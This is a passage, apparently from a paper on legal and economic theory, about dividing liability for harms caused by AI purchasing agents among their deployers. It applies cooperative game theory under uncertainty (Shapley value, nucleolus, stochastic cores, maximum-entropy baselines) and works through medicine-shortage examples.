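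Suijs, Borm and colleagues (1995), in *Cooperative games with stochastic payoffs*, point out that uncertainty causes no problem if the parties can wait for the outcome before they settle on a division. A court can wait, because people sue only after a shortage has occurred, but an insurance pool or a contract between deployers has to set its terms in advance.

### Why the two calculations agree

The Shapley value multiplies each harm figure by a fixed number and adds up the results. Taking an average does the same, so the order of the two steps makes no difference. Writing φ for the Shapley shares,

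0.2 × φ(surge harms) + 0.8 × φ(calm harms) = φ(average harms)

This is the additivity condition, applied to surge years and calm years instead of to separate claims.

The result also holds when conduct changes the chance of a harm but not its size. Suppose every shortage costs 60, and its yearly probability is 0 if both agents are cautious, 1/30 if only A is aggressive, 1/15 if only B is, and 1/5 if both are. The average harms are still 0, 2, 4 and 12. After a shortage when both were aggressive, a court can't tell whether A's conduct alone would have caused it. But the court can put the chance at one in six (1/30 divided by 1/5), provided that any shortage one agent would have caused alone would also have happened with both aggressive. The average harm from A's conduct alone is then one sixth of 60, or 10, and from B's alone it is 20, so the shares are again 25 and 35. These shares are only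 averages over what might have been true. If new evidence showed that A alone would have caused this shortage and B alone would not, A would owe all 60.

Treating a certain bill of 5 million as equivalent to a one-in-five chance of owing 25 million also assumes that deployers value a loss at its average. A small deployer may much prefer the certain bill.

### A rule that gives different answers before and after

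Unlike the Shapley value, the nucleolus is not additive. It is based on each coalition's excess, which is v(S) minus what the members of S pay. In a liability case, a positive excess means that the coalition pays less than the harm it would have caused alone. The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on.

With two deployers, this gives the same answer as the Shapley value. If A pays *a* in a surge year, B pays 60 − *a*. A's excess is then 10 − *a*, and B's is 20 − (60 − *a*), or *a* − 40. The larger excess is smallest when the two are equal, at *a* = 25.

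The rules can disagree when there are three deployers and more than one kind of harm. Suppose a market has one surge a year, equally likely to come in winter or summer. A winter surge causes harm of 12 whenever A and B are both aggressive, whatever C does. A summer surge causes harm of 12 only if all three are aggressive. The average harm is therefore 6 for A and B together, 12 for all three, and 0 for every other coalition.

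| Shares of A, B and C | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|
| Winter surge | 6, 6, 0 | 6, 6, 0 |
| Summer surge | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Average of the two | 5, 5, 2 | 5, 5, 2 |
| Calculated from average harms | 5, 5, 2 | 4.5, 4.5, 3 |

Under the nucleolus, C pays an average of 2 million if a court divides each harm as it happens and 3 million if an insurance pool divides the average harm in advance. The evidence and the conduct are the same in both cases. A and B would therefore lobby for the pool, and C would lobby for the court, which is a good reason to avoid the nucleolus in a scheme that combines a court with a pool.

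Suijs's *A Nucleolus for Stochastic Cooperative Games* defines a nucleolus for games with random payoffs and proves that it lies in the core whenever the core is not empty. That makes it attractive for deciding whether a group will stay together, but it doesn't remove the conflict over timing.

### Promised payments with a later correction

According to the survey by Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026), in *Cooperative games with uncertainty*, Abraham Charnes and Daniel Granot made the first attempt to add uncertainty to cooperative games in the 1970s. In their model, the parties first promise each other payments that they have a good chance of being able to make. Once they know the outcome, they correct the payments. The promised total is

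x(N) = the smallest t for which F(t) ≥ α

where N is the coalition of everybody, F(t) is the probability that the total turns out to be t or less, and α is a chosen level of confidence. In a liability scheme, deployers would pay provisional contributions into a fund that covers the harm with probability α, then settle the difference.

This works badly for rare harms. In the surge example, the harm is zero with probability 0.8, so the deployers promise nothing if α is 0.8 or less and the full 60 if it is higher. No choice of α produces the average of 12, and a scheme based on the median harm would collect nothing in advance.

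Charnes and Granot divide the promised amount with a "prior nucleolus", which replaces each excess with a probability. For liability, this would be the probability that a coalition's standalone harm exceeds its promised payment. If the total is 60, that probability is zero for A once it promises 10 and for B once it promises 20. Every division that charges A between 10 and 40 is therefore equally good, so the method only reproduces the limits of the liability core. Granot proved in *Cooperative Games in Stochastic Characteristic Function Form* that the prior nucleolus is unique when the distribution functions are strictly increasing, but a harm that can only be 0 or 60 doesn't meet that condition.

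For the correction, Granot suggested keeping the payments in the promised proportions. If A and B promised 25 and 35 and the harm was 48, they would pay 20 and 28. The rule is easy to administer, but it assumes that every harm has the same mix of causes. In the market with two seasons, promises in the ratio 5:5:2 would make C pay 2 million for a winter shortage it did nothing to cause.

### Separating the expected bill from the swings

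Suijs and colleagues moved away from this model mainly because it assumes that everyone is risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about averages. In their own model, party i's payment has two parts:

dᵢ + rᵢ × (X − E[X])

Here X is the actual harm and E[X] is its average. The amounts dᵢ add up to the average harm, and the nonnegative fractions rᵢ add up to 1. This lets us set each deployer's average payment, dᵢ, separately from its share, rᵢ, of any difference between the actual and average harm. With d at 5 for A and 7 for B, three choices of r give the following payments.

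| A's and B's shares of the deviation | A, surge year | A, calm year | B, surge year | B, calm year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/12 and 7/12 | 25 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 29 | −1 | 31 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 5 | 5 | 55 | −5 |

A pays 5 million on average in every row. The first row matches the ex post shares. In the last row, B acts as A's insurer, collecting 5 million from A in each calm year and paying all but 5 million of the harm in a surge. Since either deployer could in principle insure the other, the Shapley value can justify the average payments of 5 million and 7 million but can't determine the fractions.

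However, the payments depend only on the total harm, not on how it arose. In the two-season market, the harm is 12 in both winter and summer, so the deviation is always zero and C pays the same in both. A court that wanted to excuse C in winter would need a contract with separate terms for each season.

### Contracts that look fair only beforehand

Ieong and Shoham (2008), in *Bayesian Coalitional Games*, allow contracts that specify what each party receives in every possible state of the world. They assume that all parties start with the same probabilities for those states (a common prior). A contract is in the ex ante core if no coalition would prefer its own arrangement before the outcome is known, and in the ex post core if no coalition would prefer its own arrangement once the outcome is known, whatever the outcome.

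In the worked example, one agent cares only about its average payoff and the other also dislikes variation. Each would average 3.1 alone. The contract pays the second agent 3 in all five possible states, which it prefers to a variable payoff averaging 3.1, and gives the first agent an average of 4.0. Both agents prefer the contract before the state is known, so it is in the ex ante core. In one state, however, the first agent receives 3 when it could have received 5 alone, so the contract is not in the ex post core.

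The arrangement in which B insures A has the same feature. Ieong and Shoham show that, for risk-neutral parties, the ex ante test needs only average figures. In its liability form, the test requires A to pay at least 2 on average and B at least 4, and the arrangement passes. It fails the ex post test, which requires A to pay at least 10 in a surge, because A pays only 5. A court shouldn't strike down the contract for that reason, because A paid for its protection in calm years.

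Grabisch and Lorenzini criticise this ex post core for covering every state that might have occurred, when "ex post" normally refers only to the state that did occur. Their narrower reading is the natural one for a court that divides a single harm, and it reduces the problem to the ordinary liability core.

Ieong and Shoham also consider an intermediate stage, called ex interim, when each party knows something the others don't. Suppose B's forecasts reveal whether a surge is coming and A's do not. If B offers to take over A's surge bill for 5 million, A should infer that B expects a calm year, and refuse. The ex interim core accounts for such inferences by eliminating, one step at a time, the states in which some party would reject the deal. Otherwise, deployers with better forecasts could use cost-sharing contracts to exploit their rivals.

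A simpler contract fixes each party's percentage for all outcomes. Doan and Nguyen (2014), in *Robust Stable Payoff Distribution in Stochastic Cooperative Games*, define the robust core as the percentages that satisfy the core conditions in every outcome. In liability terms, a coalition's percentage must be at least the highest v(S)/v(N) across all outcomes with harm to divide. A must therefore pay at least one sixth and B at least one third, so the Shapley percentages of about 42% and 58% qualify.

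In the market with two seasons, C bears none of the harm under the robust core. A and B would have caused all the winter harm without C, so they must bear 100% of it. Because the percentages are fixed across seasons, A and B must also bear 100% of the summer harm, even though it would not have happened without C.

*Co-Investment under Revenue Uncertainty Based on Stochastic Coalitional Game Theory* (2025) relaxes the requirement so that an agreement need only be stable with at least a stated probability. This is sensible for investors, who can accept an occasional bad year. But for A and B, a division could be stable with probability 0.8 by meeting the conditions only in years without harm, when there is nothing to divide.

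### Agreements that must hold once the facts are known

All these contracts depend on the parties keeping their promises. Habis and Herings (2011), in *Transferable Utility Games with Uncertainty*, do not assume they will, and look for agreements that nobody will want to abandon after learning the outcome.

In one example, two players face two equally likely states and have a total of 1 to share in either. Player 1 could get all of it alone in the first state, and player 2 could in the second. Both dislike risk, so before the state is known they would prefer to agree on an equal split in both. But once it is known, the player who can get the full amount alone will leave the agreement and take it. The only agreement that survives gives everything to player 1 in the first state and to player 2 in the second, so neither gets the insurance that both wanted.

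Habis and Herings call the set of surviving agreements the Weak Sequential Core. An agreement belongs to it if it is in the ordinary core in every state and no coalition could find another agreement, equally safe from desertion, that all its members prefer beforehand. They prove that such an agreement exists if the game in every state is convex, meaning that a party adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one. The surge harms meet this condition, since A adds 10 alone and 40 alongside B.

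Without enforcement, B's insurance of A would fail because each company would sometimes have a reason not to pay. In a calm year, A would owe B 5 million for a harm that never occurred. After a surge, B would owe 55 million under the contract but only 35 million under an ex post apportionment. Contract law exists to prevent such defaults, so assuming no enforcement is too pessimistic for two solvent companies in the same country. The assumption is more realistic when B is abroad, or when it has only 30 million and can't pay 55 million whatever a court orders.

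If B is insolvent, what it has left must also be divided among the people it owes. Habis and Herings, in *Stochastic bankruptcy games*, tested several well-known rules for dividing a bankrupt estate when the estate and the claims are both uncertain. Only constrained equal awards gave a stable result, in the sense of lying in the Weak Sequential Core. This rule pays all claimants the same amount, except that nobody receives more than their claim. If B had 9 million left and three hospitals claimed 2, 5 and 20 million, they would receive 2, 3.5 and 3.5 million, which is harsh on the hospital that suffered most.

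### Parties that do not share a probability

A and B may not agree that the chance of a surge is 0.2. If A thinks it is 0.1 and B thinks it is 0.3, A might offer to take over 10 million of B's surge bill for 2 million a year. A expects the promise to cost 1 million a year, and B expects it to save 3 million. Each expects to gain 1 million a year, but only because they disagree about the chance of a surge. After a surge, A would owe 35 million instead of 25 million, and the victims would bear the loss if A couldn't pay.

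Grabisch and Lorenzini's model allows for differing beliefs, and for beliefs too vague to express as a single probability. It uses belief functions, which can assign weight to a set of states without dividing that weight among them. Suppose the evidence gives a weight of 0.1 to a surge, 0.7 to a calm year, and 0.2 to "one or the other". The degree of belief in a surge is then 0.1, and its plausibility, which adds the undecided weight, is 0.3.

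With these figures, the average harm is 60 × 0.1 = 6 if the calculation uses belief and 60 × 0.3 = 18 if it uses plausibility. The corresponding Shapley shares are 2.5 and 3.5 under belief, and 7.5 and 10.5 under plausibility. The lower figures are optimistic because they assume no harm wherever the evidence is unresolved. The range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure of 12, but a regulator that charged deployers in advance would still have to choose one amount for each.

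These averages can also bring back the problem of split claims. If a loss of 60 is certain in either kind of year, its value is 60. If the victims claim separately for a surge-year loss and a calm-year loss, the belief-based values are 6 and 42, which total only 48.

The theory is also less complete when the parties have different belief functions. Grabisch and Lorenzini prove a necessary condition for a contract to be in the ex ante core, but it is not sufficient.

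### When both the harm and the groupings are uncertain

If the two uncertainties are linked, treating them separately can give the wrong answer. In the earlier example with three deployers, A's standalone harm was 2 if B and C ordered separately and 6 if a shared orchestrator coordinated them. Suppose that all the harm in that market also comes from surges, which occur with probability 0.2, so that the two figures are 10 and 30 in a surge, and that the orchestrator coordinates B and C only during surges, to save time.

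B and C are then coordinated in 20% of years, and always during a surge. A's standalone harm therefore averages 0.2 × 30 = 6, and A's share is 5.33. If an expert applied the overall 20% rate to a surge, the average would be 0.2 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30) = 2.8, and A's share would be 4.27. An expert who estimated coordination from a typical month's logs would make this mistake.

Few models include both externalities and uncertainty. Habis and Csercsik's *Cooperation with Externalities and Uncertainty* uses a separate partition function for each state of the world. Their Sustainable Core, which extends the Weak Sequential Core, requires an outcome to be stable in every state after outsiders have regrouped in their own interest. It also requires that, before the state is known, no coalition has a better plan that would be just as stable afterwards. They apply it to a power grid, where generators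 and consumers must agree on how much electricity each feeds in or takes out, so that the failure of any one line doesn't overload the rest.

In the model, these outcomes are always efficient once the state is known, but may be inefficient beforehand, because parties that can't make binding commitments can't always move money from good states to bad ones. It assumes that parties can regroup after learning the state. Generators can do that when a line fails, but A, B and C can't, because their agents have already placed the orders by the time the deployers learn that demand has surged.

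Tripathi and Amit (2017), in *On stability of coalitions when externalities and stochasticity co-exist*, make the partition function random. They measure each player's dissatisfaction by the probability that it could have obtained more than the others promised it. Their "foresighted nucleolus" is the grouping of players and set of payments that make the most dissatisfied player as satisfied as possible, then the next, and so on. They prove that it always exists but may not be unique, so a court using it could find several equally valid ways to divide the liability.

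The method also requires that a coalition's chance of reaching any given payoff be at least as high when the outsiders are more divided. An orchestrator could easily break this assumption by spacing out B's and C's orders in normal weeks, which helps A, and bunching them in a surge, which hurts A. *Cooperative game under risk and externalities* (2019), which also proposes the foresighted nucleolus, attributes the risk to players' doubts about whether every member of their group can or will do its part. Because this is uncertainty about conduct, the method would need reworking to represent a surge in demand.

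*The risk-based core for cooperative games with uncertainty* (Kóczy 2019) treats the way outsiders group themselves as a financial risk. A coalition considering leaving gives extra weight to bad outcomes, for instance by averaging only the worst quarter of them. In one example, two people assembling a wardrobe have a 5% chance of getting 0, a 5% chance of getting 1, and otherwise get 3. The ordinary average is 2.75, but the average of the worst quarter is 2. If B and C had an even chance of being coordinated, the same method would put A's standalone harm at 6 instead of 4. A would then owe more only because the evidence about B and C was poor, which is hard to defend.

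*Uncertainty and Autarky* (Vaishampayan and Kamgarpour, 2026) has the most applied model, which covers how households and businesses that both use and produce electricity might form local markets. Larger markets save money through trade, but errors in forecasting demand can overload the lines. In a simulated grid with three branches and no externalities, one common market cost 249 Swiss francs with perfect forecasts, and three separate markets cost 779. With forecast noise of 20%, the common market cost 2,975 francs and the separate ones 2,058. In a second test, which included externalities and used a model of part of Lausanne's grid, the cheapest stable arrangement for five neighbours joined two of them and left the other three on their own.

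Vaishampayan and Kamgarpour assume that when some members leave a market, everyone else stays in their existing groups. The assumption is plausible for deployers over a few weeks, but not after a vendor update that moves hundreds of customers at once.

Their pricing may be more useful than their theory of groups. Each market pays for its planned electricity in advance, then pays a penalty proportional to its own forecasting error. A similar scheme could charge A for the gap between the orders it announced and those it placed. That gap is easy to measure but a poor guide to harm, because an agent that announced aggressive orders and then placed them would pay no penalty.

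### Paying for the risk or for the harm

A liability scheme could charge A 5 million and B 7 million every year for the risk they impose, or wait for a surge and then charge them 25 and 35 million. Chen's insurance toll takes the first approach by pricing each risky action by an AI agent when the agent takes it, while ordinary damages take the second.

The case for charging for risk begins with the role of luck in harm-based liability. A's agent behaves the same way in both kinds of year, yet A owes 25 million or nothing, depending on an event it doesn't control. A defender of ordinary damages can reply that damages are meant to compensate victims, and there are no victims in a calm year. Similarly, a driver who speeds but hits no one may deserve a fine but owes no damages.

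Solvency is a more practical reason to charge in advance. Suppose B has only 20 million. It can afford 7 million a year from its income but not 35 million after a surge. Under several-only liability, the victims then recover 45 of their 60 million. B's average payment falls from 7 million to 4 million although its conduct is the same, so its ex ante and ex post bills are no longer equal on average.

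Collecting the money in advance doesn't guarantee that enough will be available when victims need it. A new fund that receives 12 million at the start of each year doesn't reach 60 million until the start of its fifth year. The chance of a surge before then is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, so the fund would need a loan or its own insurance.

A charge for risk also requires an estimate of the probability of a surge, which a court doesn't need once a surge has happened. If the true probability were 0.3, the average annual harm would be 18 million, and annual payments of 12 million would fall short by a third. The mistake could go unnoticed for a long time, because there would still be a 38% chance of seeing no more than two surges in ten years. Supporters of advance charges can answer that a court also has to guess what A alone would have done in one unusual year, while a regulator can run the agents through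 thousands of simulated surges.

Those simulations are useful only if they run the same agent that A uses. If a vendor updates the agent after the assessment, A's annual charge will reflect the old behaviour. Damages after a surge would still depend on the orders the agent actually placed.

Charging both amounts in full would make A pay 10 million a year on average, twice its share. A mixed scheme can avoid this by counting the annual payments towards the final bill. For example, B could pay 4 million every year and another 15 million after a surge. Its payments would still average 7 million a year, and it would never owe more than 19 million in one year. The fund would cover the remaining 20 million of B's share in a surge. B's annual payments add up to that amount over five years, the average time between surges.

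## What does a maximum-entropy baseline assume about what the others might have done?

A liability scheme needs a baseline for the deployer outside the coalition, whether it charges A and B before a surge or after one. The baselines discussed so far assign that deployer one kind of conduct, such as caution, absence or self-interest. The alternative is to average over all its admissible actions, meaning everything it was allowed and able to do.

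Averaging over what the others might have done requires a weight for each of their admissible actions. A maximum-entropy baseline takes these weights from the probability distribution that fits the known facts and adds the fewest assumptions. If a court knows only which actions were admissible, every action gets the same weight.

### How committed is a distribution?

Shannon entropy, named after the mathematician Claude Shannon, measures how much a probability distribution leaves open. It is

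−Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over the possible actions x, p(x) is the probability of each, and an action with probability zero adds nothing. If B is certain to order cautiously, the entropy is 0. If B is equally likely to be cautious or aggressive, it is 1 bit, the most that two actions allow. If B is aggressive 30% of the time, it is 0.88 bits.

In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that anyone who reasons from partial information should choose the highest-entropy probability distribution that fits it. Any other choice would be more definite than the information justifies. For example, a court that put B's chance of caution at 90% without evidence would be making a finding of fact without saying so. Jaynes also showed that the usual rules of statistical mechanics, the physics of very large numbers of particles, follow from the principle.

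With several deployers, the distribution covers combinations of actions. A and B have four possible combinations, and the uniform distribution gives each a probability of ¼, for an entropy of 2 bits. If a court assumed instead that A and B always did the same thing, each would still be aggressive half the time, but the entropy would be only 1 bit, because A's action would reveal B's. The maximum-entropy baseline therefore treats deployers as independent unless the evidence links them. Independence is a sensible starting assumption for rival hospital groups, but if both license their agents from one vendor, someone has to add that link as a fact.

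### The medicine example with no facts

In the original example, with harms of 0, 2, 4 and 12, a uniform baseline gives the following values.

| Coalition | What the calculation averages | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | All four combinations | (0 + 2 + 4 + 12) / 4 = 4.5 |
| A | A aggressive, B either way | (2 + 12) / 2 = 7 |
| B | B aggressive, A either way | (4 + 12) / 2 = 8 |
| A and B | Nothing | 12 |

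The Shapley shares are

- A: ½ × (7 − 4.5) + ½ × (12 − 8) = 3.25
- B: ½ × (8 − 4.5) + ½ × (12 − 7) = 4.25

They add up to 7.5, the attributable harm. The other 4.5 is baseline harm, which neither deployer answers for.

This baseline has some practical advantages. It requires no evidence about profits, and a hospital group that bought from a separate supplier still pays nothing. It also keeps additivity if the court applies the same weights to every loss, so victims can't change what A owes by splitting their claim. They could do so when the baseline assumed that outsiders would prevent as much harm as possible.

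The missing 4.5 million is harder to defend, because two cautious agents would have prevented all of it. A supporter of the baseline could say that no rule required caution, so a court that measured both deployers against it would be inventing a rule after the event. That may excuse the deployers, but the victims would still be 4.5 million short. A court could instead use the baseline only to set proportions and scale the shares up to 12 million, so that A pays 5.2 million and B pays 6.8 million. These amounts are close to the 5 million and 7 million that the cautious baseline gives, but the scaled shares are no longer additive.

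The results are odder when one deployer behaves well. Suppose A was aggressive and B was cautious, so the actual harm was 2 million. The baseline harm is still 4.5 million, which makes the attributable harm −2.5 million. A owes 1.75 million, and B is due a credit of 4.25 million for ordering more carefully than the average of its options. No court would make the victims of a shortage pay the deployers, so a court would have to ignore B's credit, and the victims would recover 1.75 million of their 2 million loss.

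### Adding what the records show

If the court knows something about how A and B usually behave, the baseline should fit it. Let p be the chance that A would have ordered aggressively and q the chance that B would have, with the two independent. The shares for a week in which both were aggressive simplify to

- A: (1 − p) × (5 + 3q)
- B: (1 − q) × (7 + 3p)

Setting both deployers' chances of being aggressive to zero gives the same shares as assuming caution, 5 and 7. Setting both to ½ gives 3.25 and 4.25. If each deployer is aggressive 30% of the time, according to the records, the shares are 4.13 and 5.53, and the baseline harm falls to 2.34.

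Using a deployer's own record can also reward bad habits. If A were aggressive 90% of the time and B 30%, A would owe only 0.59 million and B would owe 6.79 million. A's habitual aggression would reduce its own share and add 1.26 million to B's. A court could avoid this by using the rate for the whole market, but if 90% of all buyers ordered aggressively, A and B would together owe just 1.74 million of the 12 million. Negligence law generally treats common practice as evidence of reasonable care, not proof of it, and a baseline fitted to market records gives common practice more weight than that.

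Records often show an average rather than a frequency for each action. Suppose the court knows only the average of some quantity f(x). Maximising entropy with that average fixed makes the logarithm of p(x) a linear function of f(x), so

p(x) = e^(−λ f(x)) / Z

Here λ is the number that produces the right average, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists call this the Gibbs form.

For instance, a regulator might have no data on individual buyers but know that the harm in comparable weeks averaged $3 million. Taking f as the harm gives a λ of about 0.088 per million dollars and these probabilities.

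| | B cautious | B aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **A cautious** | 0.346 | 0.243 |
| **A aggressive** | 0.290 | 0.121 |

A and B are no longer independent. B is aggressive 36% of the time overall, but only 29% of the time when A is, because the low average makes the worst combination especially unlikely. So when the court calculates A's standalone harm, it must decide whether to treat A's aggressive order as evidence about B. The shares are 3.64 and 5.36 if it does, and 3.68 and 5.32 if it doesn't. The difference is small here, and ignoring the evidence seems more appropriate because neither agent saw the other's order.

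Actions can also depend on one another because some combinations are impossible. *Envy-Free Decompositions of Random Assignments* (2026) considers lotteries that give each person one object. When each person's chances of receiving each object are fixed, the lottery with the highest entropy gives every assignment a probability proportional to a product of factors, one for each person-object pair in the assignment. What one person receives still depends on what the others receive, because two people can't receive the same object. Purchasing agents' orders would depend on one another in the same way if a supplier allowed only one large order a week.

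### Why entropy and not some other measure?

The uniform distribution is also the most even one by many other measures, so the choice of entropy matters only when there are facts to fit. John Shore and Rodney Johnson gave the best-known argument for choosing entropy in 1980. They derived maximum entropy by requiring a method of inference to give the same answer whenever a problem can be solved in two legitimate ways, rather than by asking which measure of uncertainty is best. For example, the method must give a single answer, and changing the units must not alter it. Facts about separate systems must also lead to the same conclusions whether an analyst handles them separately or together.

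A rival method shows what the last requirement does. Suppose a court chose the distribution with the smallest sum of squared probabilities, another reasonable definition of "most even". If A and B were each aggressive in 30% of weeks, this method would put the probability that both were aggressive in the same week at 5%, while independence gives 9%. If each were aggressive in 20% of weeks, the court would conclude that they were never aggressive in the same week, even though nothing in either deployer's records supports such a link.

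Critics have questioned whether the consistency argument leads only to Shannon's measure. *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (Krobel and Jizba, 2019) identifies a one-parameter family of entropies that the Shore–Johnson conditions allow, and its examples include weakly correlated systems. Assuming that deployers act independently is therefore partly a policy choice. A court that uses Shannon's entropy treats deployers as unconnected until someone proves a connection, which is a familiar way to allocate the burden of proof.

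Maximizing entropy also follows from consistency conditions in allocation problems. Moulin (2016), in *Entropy, desegregation, and proportional rationing*, studies how to assign students of different types to schools. Ideally every school has the same mix, but limits on places can make that impossible. Moulin's main condition is that applying the rule to any part of a good assignment on its own must reproduce that part. Together with other standard requirements, this condition selects the feasible assignment with the highest entropy.

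Suppose three schools have 100 places each, and there are 150 students of each of two types. Without limits on either type, every school takes 50 of each. If the first school can take only 20 of one type, the rule sends 65 of the remaining 130 to each of the other two schools. This entropy describes how students are spread across schools, not what anyone might have done instead.

### Claims that overlap by an unknown amount

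*Allocation Under Unknown Overlaps* (Abraham and Avraham-Re'em, 2026) is the closest recent work on dividing a total. It starts from a puzzle based on the Talmud, in which one person claims a whole garment and two others claim half of it each, but nobody knows which halves they mean. If both claim the same half, dividing each part equally among those who claim it gives shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If they claim different halves, the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

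Similar problems arise when museums share the revenue from a joint pass and know how many visitors each museum had, but not which museums each visitor saw. Advertisers may know how many buyers saw ads on each channel, but not how many saw ads on several. In general, each agent i is associated with a proportion wᵢ of a resource, and every part of the resource is associated with at least one agent, so the proportions add up to at least 1. If the overlaps were known, each part would be divided equally among the agents associated with it. That division is the Shapley value of a game in which a coalition's value is the part of the resource associated with no agent outside the coalition.

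In 1902 the Talmudist Moshe Diskin solved the garment problem by treating the two half-claims as unrelated, so that each covers half of the other. The garment then has four equal quarters. The first claimant alone claims one quarter, shares a quarter with each of the others, and shares the last quarter with both. This gives

- first claimant: ¼ × (1 + ½ + ½ + ⅓) = 7/12
- each of the others: ¼ × (½ + ⅓) = 5/24

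Abraham and Avraham-Re'em extend this answer with a condition they call resource consistency. One agent's association splits the resource into the part it covers and the rest. On each part, the other agents' associations keep their relative sizes, and across both parts they keep their original totals. Dividing the two parts separately and adding the shares, weighted by the parts' sizes, must give the same result as dividing the whole resource.

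The garment example passes this test. On the half that the second claimant claims, the three claims are for all, all and half, and Diskin's method gives 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6. On the other half, the claims are for all, nothing and half, and the method gives 3/4, 0 and 1/4. The average of the two divisions is again 7/12, 5/24 and 5/24.

The main theorem states that exactly one rule satisfies resource consistency together with counterparts of Shapley's efficiency, symmetry and null player conditions. None of these conditions involves entropy, but the paper proves that the rule is the same as dividing each part equally under the pattern of overlaps with the highest entropy.

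Diskin's method works only if somebody claims everything. If three people each claim half and the claims are independent, one eighth of the object belongs to nobody. The economist Barry O'Neill had suggested repeating the lottery on the unclaimed part until none was left, but each claim would then cover 57% of the object instead of 50%. The new rule corrects this by first shrinking every claim by an overlap factor c, which solves

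c = 1 − Π (1 − c wᵢ)

and then discarding whatever nobody claims. For three half-claims, c is about 0.76. Each claimant ends up with exactly half, and any other claimant covers about 38% of that half.

The rule lacks two properties that other methods have. One is bilateral consistency, which requires that if all but two claimants take their shares and leave, applying the rule to what is left gives the remaining two the same shares as before. If the third claimant in the garment problem left with 5/24, the usual method for two claimants would give the second claimant 6/24 instead of 5/24. The better-known Talmud rule is consistent in this way, but it can produce shares that no pattern of overlaps would justify.

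The rule also fails additivity. Suppose the first and second claimants both claim all of the left half, and the first and third both claim all of the right half. Dividing each half separately gives them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of the garment, while using only their total claims gives 7/12, 5/24 and 5/24. This failure is less serious than it would be in a rule with full information, because splitting the garment reveals that the two half-claims do not overlap.

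A court could use the rule if it knew how much harm each deployer could have prevented but not how those amounts overlapped. With only two deployers, entropy makes no difference. A and B could have prevented 8 and 10 out of 12, so the overlap must be 6, and the shares are 5 and 7. In the market with three, if B and C order separately, the amounts for A, B and C are 6, 5 and 5 out of 12. The rule gives A 4.58 and B and C 3.71 each, while the full table of harms gives 4 each. The results differ because the rule assumes some overlap between every pair, when B's and C's preventable harms each overlap only with A's. The rule therefore treats less of A's preventable harm as shared and charges A more.

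The entropy in this work measures uncertainty about how claims to a known total overlap, not about what the parties might have done. The rule takes the amounts 8 and 10 as given. To calculate them, someone must already have decided what A and B would have done instead.

### Averages over actions in machine learning

No published liability rule appears to use a maximum-entropy baseline over admissible actions. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* uses equal weights, but applies them to the paths along which a loss could spread. *Minimum Entropy Submodular Optimization (and Fairness in Cooperative Games)* (2014) combines entropy with a "baseline" in cooperative games, but its baseline is a division of costs that people consider reasonable, such as the Shapley shares. The paper measures how far other divisions in the core can depart from that baseline.

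The nearest parallel is in training AI agents to cooperate. When a team receives one shared reward, the training method has to estimate how much each agent contributed. COMA does this by comparing the team's result with an average over all the actions available to one agent, weighted by how likely that agent currently is to choose each. *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control* (Huang, 2027) replaces the average with an action drawn at random from the agent's past experience, which lets the method handle actions that vary continuously, such as a steering angle. In simulated driving tasks, it outperformed COMA and several other methods, and drawing one past action worked better than averaging several.

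These methods change one agent's action at a time and keep the others' real actions, as the but-for test does. If A and B were each equally likely to choose either action, COMA's comparison would give A 12 − 8 = 4 and B 12 − 7 = 5. The total is 9, more than the attributable harm of 7.5. Double counting matters little in training, where the figures only need to move each agent's behavior in the right direction, but a court can't collect the same loss twice.

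Huang also lets the default move towards whatever the agent does most often. This helps in judging whether an agent has improved, but in court it would again allow habit as an excuse.

### The answer depends on the list

The main objection to a uniform baseline is that it depends on how someone describes the actions. Suppose B's contract lists two ways to order aggressively, one through each of two wholesalers, with the same effect on patients. B now has three admissible actions, two of them aggressive, so q rises from ½ to ⅔ although the shortage has not changed. If the contract instead lists two equivalent ways to order cautiously, q falls to ⅓.

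| B's list of actions | A's share | B's share | Baseline harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cautious, one aggressive | 3.25 | 4.25 | 4.50 |
| One cautious, two aggressive | 3.50 | 2.83 | 5.67 |
| Two cautious, one aggressive | 3.00 | 5.67 | 3.33 |

The extra aggressive option saves B 1.42 million. A pays 0.25 million of that, and the victims lose the remaining 1.17 million.

The problem can arise even without duplicate entries or deliberate padding. Suppose B may place orders that cover anything from one to ten weeks of need, and any order for more than four weeks is aggressive. If every number of weeks is equally likely, the chance of an aggressive order is 6/9, or ⅔. But B's contract could instead state the number of orders per year, which would range from 5.2 to 52. Aggressive ordering then means fewer than 13 orders a year, and if every number is equally likely, the chance is 7.8/46.8, or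 ⅙. With A's chances left even, B owes 2.83 million under the first description of the same contract and 7.08 million under the second.

The same ambiguity affects how outsiders are grouped. A uniform distribution over the five groupings of B, C and D gives each a weight of 1/5, but the averaging value gives 1/3 to the grouping with everyone together and 1/6 to each of the other four. Those weights come from the Chinese restaurant process, in which *Random partitions, potential, value, and externalities* (Casajus, Funaki and Huettner, 2024) describes the tables as round. If the order around each table counts, three people can be seated in six ways, which correspond to the six permutations of three people. One seats everyone apart, three seat a pair together and the third person alone, and two seat all three together, in either order. The averaging value's weights are therefore also uniform,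 but over permutations instead of groupings.

Both sets of weights therefore have maximum entropy, but in this case there is another basis for choosing between them. Casajus and colleagues prove that, in the class of rules they study, only the restaurant weights ensure that a party with no effect on anyone always gets zero. That condition doesn't help in choosing between lists of orders, because a deployer whose conduct never affects the harm owes nothing under any list.

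Giving up maximum entropy wouldn't solve the problem either. Halpern and Koller show in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* that any method that ignores irrelevant information and never depends on how the facts are described can do little more than draw the conclusions that follow logically from those facts. In the medicine example, a court that used such a method and knew only that both actions were admissible could conclude little more than that A owes between 0 and 8 million and B between 0 and 10 million. Complete independence from description also conflicts with even a weak presumption that separate things are unrelated. A court that wants a single figure must therefore accept some dependence on how it describes the case.

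### Who decides what counts as one action?

Halpern and Koller suggest a compromise in which the answer stays the same under some changes of description but not all. They construct methods of this kind with relative entropy, which measures how far a distribution departs from a chosen starting point. In place of maximising entropy, the court would minimise

Σ p(x) log [p(x) / m(x)]

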